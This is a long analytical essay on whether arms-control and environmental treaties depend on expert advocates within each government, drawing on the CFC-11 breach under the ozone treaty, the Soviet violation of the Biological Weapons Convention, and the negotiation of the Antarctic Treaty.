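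The clearest breach came after 2010, when all countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. The next year Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

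Chinese authorities responded with inspections and prosecutions. Later measurements showed that worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and that emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level.

China had ozone specialists in official positions by this time, but they did not prevent the breach. Private firms evading the government seem to have been responsible, so the case differs from one in which a state secretly violates an agreement. Advocates in Beijing may have helped to organise the crackdown. But foreign scientists detected the emissions, and they could do so only because the gas crossed the border and two monitoring stations happened to lie downwind.

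Much of the world has no such stations nearby. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed building more in poorly covered regions, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how to run them. They also considered a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. In their decision, they asked the treaty's scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily.

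The payments may be weakening too. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the same meeting that the treaty's technical panel put the fund's needs for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Most of the money will go towards replacing two later groups of gases, HCFCs and HFCs. HFCs warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, and the parties added them to the treaty in 2016. So far, almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). If developing countries comply mainly because others pay, the smaller fund should start to reduce their compliance by the end of the decade.

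The ozone layer is recovering slowly. If governments keep their present policies, ozone should return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A new assessment will update these estimates, and its full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

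A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole would have been even larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

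One of the original treaty's exemptions could now slow this down. The negotiators exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because they expected production to decline and only about 0.5 percent to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a *Nature Communications* study that found this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. The researchers estimate that, at current rates, the leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Governments discussed the problem at their November 2025 meeting but postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

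## Does an agreement hold without expert advocates inside each party? Biological weapons

The Chinese foam makers who used banned CFC-11 hid it from their own government, but the Soviet government itself violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, signed it on the first day and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The United States had renounced its own programme before the treaty existed.

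The Soviet Union may have broken the agreement on biological weapons because it lacked expert advocates of restraint. American biologists had campaigned against germ weapons, while the Soviet Union's best-connected biologist had asked for more of them. But the breach might be explained just as well by the fact that no inspectors could visit Soviet laboratories, or by the programme's secrecy, which meant that few Soviet scientists knew there was anything to object to. The case therefore doesn't establish that an agreement holds only if each side has such advocates.

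### Why the United States stopped

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, learned about the American biological weapons programme in 1963 while advising the government's arms control agency. He came to think these weapons were a poor choice for a country that already had nuclear ones, because if the US Army showed they worked, poorer countries would have a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), he encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons.

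In 1969 he also gained a way to reach President Richard Nixon through Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. Kissinger was looking into the subject for Nixon when the two ran into each other at an airport. Another biologist, the Nobel Prize winner Joshua Lederberg, advised the arms control agency during the treaty talks. The United States therefore scores 3 on the constituency scale.

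The government had military reasons to stop as well. Officials who reviewed the programme in 1969 doubted that commanders could rely on weapons that acted slowly and depended on the weather. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the most reluctant to give the programme up, but had no strong case for needing it.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare altogether and limited the programme to defensive research. He promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile and did not give up the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Many scientists had objected to those too. The scientists got what they wanted on the weapon that the armed forces valued least, so military judgement probably set the limits of their influence.

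Meselson may have had more effect on the narrower question of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Nixon's announcement left it unclear whether the army could keep working on them, and in February 1970 he gave them up too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him with that decision. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in their history of Nixon's policy, put more weight on the president's political instincts.

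### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. Until then, negotiators had usually treated chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet Union wanted to keep them together and warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The Americans replied that many armies kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them and would be slow to give them up.

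The Soviet delegation suddenly gave way on 30 March 1971. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* told Kissinger the same day that the new Soviet draft looked very similar to the British one. The reasons for the change remain unclear. By August the two superpowers had submitted identical texts. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

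Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty also bans weapons designed to deliver them, and it gave parties nine months to destroy what they had. Defensive work is legal, so two laboratories may do nearly the same work but only one may violate the treaty, because their purposes differ.

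The treaty has no inspection system. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. Leitenberg (2014) says in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the superpowers deleted on-site verification from the British draft, but Tucker and Mahan say the draft never contained it.

Some governments noticed the weakness at the time. The UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to 0, but France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate. France then banned biological weapons under its own law in June 1972 without signing the treaty. China called the convention a "sham", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*.

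Britain and the United States had already given up what the treaty banned, so it required little change from them, but complying would have required a great deal from the Soviet Union. American compliance is therefore weaker evidence for the value of expert advocates than it first appears. The campaign against the weapons may have helped to end the American programme, but by 1972 the government had little left to cheat with and little desire to rebuild the programme.

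### What Soviet biologists told their leaders

The Soviet programme dated from 1928. By the late 1960s some officials in the defence ministry thought that it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. A similar argument prevailed in Washington. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the argument failed in Moscow because General Yefim Smirnov, the military doctor who ran the programme, found an ally among the country's leading scientists.

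Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young biochemist, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and he wanted money to catch up. Genetic engineering was just beginning, and he appears to have told the leadership that the Americans would use it to make new weapons.

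The best account of Ovchinnikov's campaign comes second-hand from Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov had written to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 about the need for modern biological weapons. Pasechnik never saw the memorandum, but friends in the academy had described it to him. He was sure that Ovchinnikov could not have sent it without the backing of senior academicians, including the academy's president.

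Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme, much the same about Ovchinnikov's influence. Several thought he was not interested in the weapons themselves. People attribute to him, perhaps wrongly, the remark that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

Ovchinnikov's position helps explain why an able biologist would argue for germ weapons. Zilinskas quotes the historian Nikolai Krementsov, who described Soviet science under Stalin as wholly dependent on a single patron, the party-state. Party committees approved appointments down to the heads of laboratories, and this had changed little by the 1970s. Meselson worked at a private university and could criticise the army without depending on it for money. An American biologist who wanted a better laboratory could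 apply to the National Institutes of Health, whereas Ovchinnikov had reason to think that only the military would pay for one.

The government was planning the new programme while it negotiated the ban.

| Date | Treaty | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 or early 1971 | Soviet delegates reject a separate ban on biological weapons | Ovchinnikov reportedly writes to the Central Committee |
| 1971 | In March the Soviet Union accepts a separate ban; in August it submits a joint text with the United States | A secret edict orders the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation; at the end of the year the Central Committee approves a huge expansion |
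| April 1972 | The Soviet Union signs | Preparations continue |
| 1973 | Governments are still ratifying | A further decree assigns work to civilian and academy institutes |
| March 1975 | The treaty comes into force | The programme is now in breach |

Biopreparat gave the programme a plausible civilian cover, because the country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and animal feed. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it came to run 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an Aral Sea island. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, gives the number of scientists, engineers and support staff as 65,000.

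The Soviet Union rates a 1 at the time it signed, with a note that experts there organised against restraint. It had many specialists, but the ones historians can identify near the leadership wanted the weapons. A 2 is possible, because the documents on the decision are still secret and a biologist who objected in private would have left little trace. A 3 is hard to believe, because any such biologist would have had to compete with a weapons advocate who advised the Politburo directly.

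So the Soviet case is evidence against the claim that a government will not sign without expert advocates at home. It is weaker evidence about whether a government needs them to accept a demanding agreement, because one that intends to cheat has not really accepted the terms. Zilinskas quotes a remark attributed to Leonid Brezhnev in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and carry on with their military programmes. If Brezhnev said it, signing was simply a way to improve relations with Washington while giving up little.

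### Sverdlovsk and the visiting scientists

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but could not prove it. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that outsiders would find it hard to tell a breach of the treaty from legitimate medical research.

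Scientists on both sides tried to clear the matter up. Meselson went to Moscow in August 1986 and talked to health officials who had dealt with the outbreak. That October, a US National Academy of Sciences group led by Lederberg met Soviet biologists for two days at Ovchinnikov's institute, although Ovchinnikov was abroad. According to the institute's later director, the decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985 had made it one of the main sites for what he called "biosecurity programs".

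The American minutes, which the National Academy of Sciences marked "privileged", describe a friendly discussion. Both delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. A Soviet political scientist said he did not think anyone was violating the treaty. A doctor who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk lectured for two hours and showed slides of the autopsies. Lederberg hoped this would end "a needless point of controversy" between the two countries.

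The Soviet account was false. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and several colleagues went to Sverdlovsk and worked out where the victims had been. They reported in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and that at least 66 people had died.

Some of the Soviet scientists may have believed what they told the Americans. Several said privately that officials had first briefed them about Sverdlovsk to prepare them for the meeting. This seriously limits what track-two dialogue can do about compliance. A Soviet physicist at the Pugwash Conferences could check for himself whether decoys would fool an interceptor, but an American biologist in Moscow could not check what was happening in a closed laboratory, and the people who knew were either absent or lying.

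Lederberg told the meeting that he had always advised his own government against biological weapons and believed any informed medical scientist would do the same. He feared that governments might develop them if they "lacked good advice from scientists who knew its danger". But the Soviet government had taken advice from a very good scientist who recommended developing biological weapons.

### From detection to admission

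Pasechnik defected in October 1989 and told British and American officials about the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and their senior officials raised it with Soviet leaders up to fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. In a February 1991 report quoted by Meselson, Bush told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty.

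In 1992, under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. In September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its biological facilities to their experts. Western money then helped to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and visitors could confirm the change. But the Russian military kept its three main laboratories closed to visitors, and the talks about them ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, the government again said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

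### Would expert advocates have prevented the breach?

Ovchinnikov's campaign probably explains why a stagnant programme grew into a vast one. Leitenberg names a small group of senior academicians among the forces that kept it going, along with the military directorate in charge and the commission that oversaw the arms industry. This fits the view that every side needs its own experts, but not in the way Adler and Haas describe. They expected experts at home to discourage a government from evading its promises, but these experts helped to plan the evasion. The Soviet government would therefore have been more likely to comply without influential biologists.

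The armed forces might have wanted the weapons anyway. Soviet planners believed they were behind the United States in strategic arms, and they tended to copy any new American technology. The Soviet Union had also fought border clashes with China in 1969. Zilinskas concludes that Ovchinnikov's influence was vital but had to work through the General Staff, which had the final say over weapons programmes. An equally prominent biologist who argued for restraint could have strengthened the officers who already thought the programme useless, but we can only guess whether that would have been enough.

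The lack of inspection is the main rival explanation. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the good chance of keeping the programme secret. The ABM Treaty is a useful comparison because the same leaders signed it a few weeks later.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | April 1972 | May 1972 |
| Soviet scientists close to the leadership | Argued for the weapons | Argued for limits |
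| Could the other side check? | Hardly at all | Mostly, by satellite |
| What the Soviet Union did | Ran a large secret programme | Built one illegal radar, and later admitted it |

The two treaties differ in both advice and inspection, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more. The Soviet leaders also wanted limits on American missile defences, and had less to gain from American restraint on biological weapons after Nixon had already given them up.

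The United States ended its programme even though it faced no inspections either, so a lack of inspections does not always lead to cheating. Inspection would also have been difficult. Lederberg told the 1986 meeting that defining forbidden work might be harder than verifying it, because illegal production needed only a fairly small site and much the same equipment as medical research.

Detection alone did not end the Soviet programme. Western governments had a well-placed informant by the end of 1989, but two years of protests achieved little. They made more progress when Russia was weak and wanted their help. Routine inspections in the 1970s would have made the Soviet Union more likely to be caught, but other governments would still have needed a way to make it stop.

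Inspections of American sites might have helped too. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told many people in the Soviet programme that the United States was still making germ weapons and that they had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial. Until mid-1971, American agencies had also fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing programme. Leitenberg doubts that the reports changed Soviet policy. The Central Committee papers that he and Zilinskas obtained never mention them, although those papers date only from 1986 onwards.

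Secrecy is the third possible explanation. Few people even within the General Staff knew about the programme, and staff needed a special clearance to work on it. A two-volume interview study of former Soviet military planners does not contain the word "biological". A foreign ministry lawyer or university microbiologist who might have objected had no safe way to find out what the programme was doing. The treaty added to this secrecy and so made dissent harder. Zilinskas says the programme was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal.

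But secrecy cannot explain the original decision, because Ovchinnikov knew what was at stake, could speak to Brezhnev and chose to promote the programme. Secrecy matters more for the two decades afterwards, when it may have kept new advocates from appearing. Gorbachev listened to physicists who wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that he had a comparable biologist to turn to. He was also dealing with generals who lied to him, food shortages in Moscow and a country that was falling apart.

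The evidence supports a modest version of the claim about compliance, that a government is less likely to cheat if some of its specialists oppose the weapon and can find out what the government is doing. The American experience suggests that specialists' access to information matters as much as their opposition. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA official had kept a small store of toxin after Nixon ordered its destruction. By 1986 the American delegates in Moscow could describe a budget of about $40 million for defensive research, close scrutiny in Congress and a lawsuit against a planned test laboratory, which the plaintiffs had based on environmental law rather than the treaty. Legislators, journalists and judges did much of this oversight, and biologists could help them because the information was public.

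### Signatories with nothing to give up

Nearly 190 countries are now party to the treaty, and most have never had a biological weapons programme. Many had no specialists in the subject when they signed, so they belong at 0. They are counterexamples to the claim that no government signs without expert advocates.

They do not refute anything more interesting. *Germ warfare pact nearer*, a press report from August 1971, noted that critics called earlier agreements, such as the ban on placing weapons on the seabed, "non-armament measures" because they banned what no nation had yet done. The report treated the new draft as different because it required states to destroy weapons. For a country without weapons, however, the biological treaty was like the earlier agreements. Such a country gave up only an option it had probably never considered, and its neighbours promised the same.

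It could also hope for something in return, since Article X promises parties "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. This was never much of an incentive, though. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that the treaty has no institution to organise the help and that each party decides for itself what the article requires.

These countries' compliance is therefore weak evidence about whether experts are needed. South Africa is a more informative case because it did want weapons. It had belonged to the treaty since 1975 and started a secret chemical and biological programme in 1981 under a military doctor. As in the Soviet Union, a specialist with access to the government ran the programme rather than opposing it.

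The treaty may still have discouraged other countries from seeking biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on its meetings for twenty years, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that these weapons have spread less widely than many people feared and that the convention deserves a good deal of the credit. Their doubtful military value could also explain some of the limited spread. And because the treaty has no inspectors, it is hard to know how many secret programmes have gone undetected.

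### The attempt to add inspections

Yeltsin's admission strengthened the case for inspection. Government experts were already studying the technical options, and they produced a consensus report in 1993. In September 1994 the parties agreed to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. A draft protocol, nearly complete by 2001, would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, and allowed an international body to visit them and investigate suspected breaches.

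In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. Drug manufacturers also worried about trade secrets. Some American scientists, including a group at the Federation of American Scientists, had spent years arguing for a protocol, but other specialists shared the government's doubts.

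The United States probably belonged at 2 by then, with organised expert opposition. It had one of the strongest communities of arms control biologists in the world, but it still refused a deeper agreement. Specialists can evidently agree that a weapon is dangerous and still differ on whether a particular agreement would control it.

Dando and Whitby (2025), who worked with civil society groups on the protocol, describe a two-decade stalemate before the American position shifted in 2022. That year the parties set up a working group to consider seven subjects, including compliance and verification. It decides by consensus, so any party can block its report.

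Delegates had provisionally agreed on about 93.5 percent of the draft report by the end of their August 2026 session. Russia and Iran have raised most of the objections in recent sessions. The United States has also questioned wording about legally binding verification and opposed letting non-parties such as the European Union contribute to a cooperation fund. The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. A review conference follows in 2027.

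The draft would set up another open-ended group to discuss verification, a body to organise the help promised under Article X, and a scientific advisory mechanism similar to the ozone treaty's panels. It would not create inspections, even if everyone accepts it. The scientific advisory body could help countries without specialists of their own. Several delegations have only one person available for most of the talks, and other governments paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August.

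Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic. He also warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

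## Do experts cause agreement or serve governments that want it? The Antarctic Treaty

All twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had sent scientists to study the region, and in several of these countries scientists also advised officials on Antarctic policy. The treaty has kept weapons tests off the continent ever since. But it is weaker evidence than it looks that agreements need experts on every side, because the governments had sent the scientists partly to support territorial claims and keep watch on rivals. They may have wanted a treaty for their own reasons and found the scientists useful in getting one.

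### Rival claims

By the mid-1950s Britain, France, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which points towards South America. Time's *The Antarctic thaw over the ice* reported in 1959 that the British called it Graham Land, the Chileans O'Higgins Land and the Argentines San Martín Land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

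Britain had claimed the peninsula in 1908, in a decree that mistakenly included part of Patagonia. Argentina and Chile made their claims during the Second World War and presented them as resistance to British imperialism, according to Adrian Howkins's *Frozen Empires* (2008). All three governments built bases to strengthen their claims. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, one of the few Antarctic events of the period that made news, according to the historian Peter Beck.

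Diplomats had already tried to settle the dispute. In 1948 the United States proposed that eight countries run the continent jointly, without the Soviet Union, and a Chilean law professor, Julio Escudero, suggested freezing the claims for some years. Neither plan won enough support. From 1949, Britain, Argentina and Chile told one another each year that they would send no warships south of 60 degrees latitude, apart from routine visits. Both the proposed freeze and these naval limits came before the scientific programme that is usually credited with producing the treaty.

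### The International Geophysical Year

That programme was the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a coordinated study of the earth, oceans and atmosphere that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Antarctica was a special focus, and twelve countries spent about $280 million there.

Lloyd Berkner proposed the IGY in 1950 at a dinner of American scientists in Maryland, held for the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman. Berkner was also writing a report on science and foreign relations for the State Department. A secret annex to the report stated that more contact with foreign scientists would make it easier to gather intelligence. The committee that ran the IGY represented international scientific unions rather than countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the IGY's origins. It therefore resembled the cross-border communities that Haas describes, although Berkner,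 one of its leaders, was also thinking about American security.

Politics came up as soon as the delegates discussed Antarctica. At a planning meeting in Paris in July 1955, the Soviet representative arrived three days late and announced a base at the South Pole, a site the Americans had already chosen. He quickly settled for the "Pole of Relative Inaccessibility", the point furthest from any ocean. Argentina and Chile asked the meeting to declare that IGY research would not affect sovereignty. The French chairman at first refused, because even such a statement would bring politics into a scientific body. The delegates eventually accepted it as a "Gentleman's Agreement", partly because Western governments feared that the Soviet Union would use its research to stake a claim.

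The scientists cooperated by pooling their results in international data centres, and an Argentine meteorologist worked at the American base that collected weather reports from the whole continent. But governments also competed. Britain put a new station, Halley, close to Argentina's Belgrano base. When the Argentines objected that the two would duplicate each other's work, British scientists replied that their experiments would be different.

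### The treaty

American, British, Australian and New Zealand officials began secret talks on Antarctica's future in the second half of 1957. The Americans first wanted to keep the Soviet Union out. The British thought this impossible, and by March 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed. According to a National Security Council record posted by the human rights group ICAAD, Dulles saw no way to remove the Soviet Union from Antarctica except by force, and thought demilitarising the continent would meet American needs.

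In May 1958 Eisenhower announced that he had invited eleven other governments to talks on Antarctica (*Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, 1958). They were the seven with territorial claims there and the four others that had done Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year: the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Preparatory meetings began in June, mostly at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. For several months the Soviet delegates would discuss only procedure. The formal conference opened on 15 October 1959, and the twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December.

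| Subject | What the National Archives of Australia's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) records | What governments gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Peaceful purposes only, with no military bases, manoeuvres or weapons tests; armed forces may support research | Little, since nobody had weapons there and navies could still supply the stations |
| Claims | Nobody renounces or recognises a claim, and nobody may make a new one or enlarge an old one | Claimants lose most of their control over who enters; the superpowers lose the option of claiming land |
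| Nuclear explosions | No explosions and no dumping of radioactive waste | An option that a few officials had considered |
| Inspection | Members with a vote may send observers to any station at any time | Secrecy at remote research stations |
| Research | Freedom to do research, with exchange of plans, staff and results | Little, because it continued the practice of the IGY |

The Antarctic Treaty cleverly freezes territorial claims, so nothing a government does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken anyone's claim. The Soviet Union could run a station in the Australian sector for fifty years without gaining any right to the land, and Australia could let it stay without weakening its own claim. Argentina and Chile no longer had to build a hut every time Britain built one.

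Inspection was a larger concession for the Soviet Union, which had resisted letting foreign inspectors into its own territory. But there were few secrets at a weather station, and Soviet officials would find inspectors much harder to accept at a nuclear plant. The treaty has no expiry date, but since 1991 any voting member has been able to call a conference to review it.

### The case for the scientists

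Dian Olson Belanger's *Deep Freeze* presents the treaty as the result of scientists' successful cooperation. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Around the world in 365 days* likewise says the IGY led to the treaty and to the Special (now Scientific) Committee on Antarctic Research, which international scientific unions set up in 1958 to continue the cooperation. While the diplomats were still arguing about procedure, Soviet and American scientists were planning their next season through this committee. That would have made it harder to argue that the two countries could not share the continent.

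The IGY also affected at least one important decision. In 1957 the American government meant to claim a large part of Antarctica but planned not to announce the claim until the IGY was no longer a major consideration, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). In January 1958 Paul Daniels, the department's Antarctic specialist, told the military chiefs that a claim during the IGY would have "unfortunate repercussions". By the time the IGY ended, the treaty talks were under way and a claim would have ruined them. It might also have provoked a Soviet claim. The IGY therefore gave the diplomats time, although Daniels also worried about offending allies and starting a debate at the United Nations.

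Science also gave Western governments a reason to admit the Soviet Union. They could invite it as one of twelve countries doing research in Antarctica, without conceding that it had any right to territory.

But the Soviet Union had bases in Antarctica only because of the IGY. Three of its four active stations were on land that Australia claimed, and the Australian government worried that the stations might one day support missiles or submarines. Turchetti, Naylor and colleagues (2008) argue in *On thick ice* that the treaty was a response to this threat to the "free world". Between the failed plans of 1948 and the successful treaty of 1959, the IGY had created both a habit of cooperation and a Soviet presence that frightened every claimant, so we cannot tell which mattered more by comparing the two dates.

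### The case that governments used the scientists

Eisenhower had already asked for talks with friendly governments about sharing control of Antarctica eighteen months before the International Geophysical Year began, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). He wanted the scientists to achieve their aims too, but as a separate matter.

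The officials who planned the treaty were frank about using science to keep some countries out. They intended to admit only countries with a "direct and substantial interest" in Antarctica, which in practice meant countries that did research there. Lord Hood, a British diplomat, said this would exclude "the Soviet puppets and other undesirables". In its *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, the U.S. State Department told American delegates to oppose any rule that let in countries with "a merely political interest in Antarctica". India had asked the United Nations in 1956 to discuss the continent's future, but it had no expedition there and got no invitation.

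American officials also knew what their scientists wanted, but nobody at the January 1958 meeting with the military chiefs treated the scientists' opinion as decisive. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Daniels mentioned that scientists generally favoured international control. Admiral Arleigh Burke replied that scientists usually did, and that it was not always for the best. A Defense Department official then said that the basic issue was which arrangement would leave the United States best placed against the Soviet Union.

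Klaus Dodds and Beck had already written about politicians' use of Antarctic science. Howkins agrees with much of their account but thinks the scientists' findings also changed British policy. Britain's Antarctic survey cost taxpayers £200,000 a year beyond what whaling taxes brought in, and whaling was collapsing. In May 1957 an internal review of the empire said that the IGY would help show whether the territory held valuable minerals. Scientists found none worth mining. In the model of joining, this finding lowered *C*, the cost of giving something up, although nobody had argued that Antarctica was dangerous.

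The timing weakens this explanation. Britain brought a detailed plan for an international regime to the secret talks when the IGY had barely started. The research probably confirmed what British officials already suspected, as Howkins partly concedes, and the expense of the dispute alone may have been enough to change their minds.

The same findings had little effect on Argentina and Chile. Evidence about minerals could persuade a government that wanted Antarctica for its resources, but these two regarded their sectors as national territory. Chile's foreign minister had said in 1947 that the country would have to defend its sector even if it contained nothing of value, because it was part of Chile. Both governments had taught their citizens this view, for instance by requiring every national map to include the Antarctic claim. They joined the talks because they feared Soviet bases and a United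 Nations takeover, and thought they would be safer inside the conference than outside it.

The treaty was therefore harder to accept in Argentina than in Britain. Critics in Buenos Aires called it a sale of national territory. President Arturo Frondizi travelled to an Argentine base on Deception Island to defend the treaty, and his party's majority carried it through the Chamber of Deputies in 1961. The British Parliament had approved it the year before with little opposition.

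### Who wanted the ban on nuclear explosions?

Scientists might have demanded a ban on nuclear explosions because of the danger, so the ban is a useful test of their influence.

The idea first came up in 1956, when Indian diplomats said they feared nuclear tests in Antarctica might upset the world's climate. Krishna Menon, the politician behind the proposal, spoke of "blowing off the ice-cap". British nuclear scientists called this "scientific rubbish". They had calculated that melting the ice at the North Pole would take at least 100,000 tons of uranium-235, while a single bomb contained kilograms. Their calculation did not address the more reasonable worry about fallout. Some British officials thought Antarctica might be a good place for tests, and their government refused to rule them out.

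By October 1959 the twelve delegations had agreed to ban nuclear weapons tests in Antarctica. Four days into the conference, Argentina surprised them by proposing to ban every nuclear explosion there, whatever its purpose. The United States objected. It had set up a programme in 1957 to study nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging harbours, and its delegates used the interests of science to argue against the stricter ban, saying it could hold back research.

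Argentina's motives are uncertain. Its delegates warned of radioactive fallout, a serious concern for a country so close to the peninsula. But Americas Quarterly's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions* reports that the Americans suspected diplomats who sided with the opposition of trying to embarrass Frondizi before an election. Howkins thinks the delegation may have been trying to wreck the talks. Neither account mentions Argentine scientists pressing for the ban.

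Argentina and Australia then offered a compromise that would allow non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Herman Phleger reported the responses to Washington in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. The Soviet Union wanted to delete the exception but would also accept a treaty that did not mention the subject. New Zealand's first choice was a complete ban. Chile opposed nuclear tests but was willing to allow atomic energy if every party approved.

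Argentina also disliked the article on freedom of research, because it would let Soviet scientists go anywhere in the Argentine sector. On 12 November Phleger suggested that Argentina and Chile might accept the article in exchange for treaty protection from fallout. Four days later the Argentine delegate agreed to a revised version of the article, on condition that the treaty also dealt with nuclear explosions.

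The final text bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. If all the voting members later join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, the rules of that agreement will apply there too. Americas Quarterly concludes that the United States gave in, while Howkins emphasises a Soviet concession on prior consent. The wording gives both accounts some support, because members cannot approve explosions case by case but can replace the ban through a general agreement.

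Americas Quarterly gives three American motives for accepting the ban: winning a propaganda success, keeping Soviet missiles out, and denying communist China an unregulated foothold. The United States also had no plans for an explosion in Antarctica. It did want nuclear power there, and from 1962 to 1972 it ran a reactor at McMurdo Station that contaminated more than 12,000 tons of soil.

Experts may have had more effect on the Soviet position. The Soviet delegate called the ban a matter of principle and linked it to the talks in Geneva on ending nuclear tests. Some Soviet weapons physicists already opposed testing. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov published an estimate of the deaths that fallout would cause, and Igor Kurchatov, who ran the bomb programme's main institute, asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev not to resume tests. Khrushchev refused, though he stopped testing later that year.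 The physicists' argument may have made a total ban in Antarctica more attractive to Moscow, but nobody has traced the delegate's instructions to them.

### Restraint or access?

Most of the specialists who took part wanted to continue working in Antarctica, which is a different aim from keeping weapons out. Few seem to have told their governments that the continent needed protection from a dangerous technology.

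| Government | What its Antarctic specialists wanted | Rating | Main reasons for signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Access and international control | 1, or 3 on a generous reading | Preventing Soviet military bases; ending a quarrel among allies |
| Britain | Access; some also wanted an international regime | 1, or 3 on a generous reading | Ending an expensive dispute while keeping influence |
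| Soviet Union | Permanent stations and access to the whole continent | 1 | A say in Antarctica's future; no Western monopoly |
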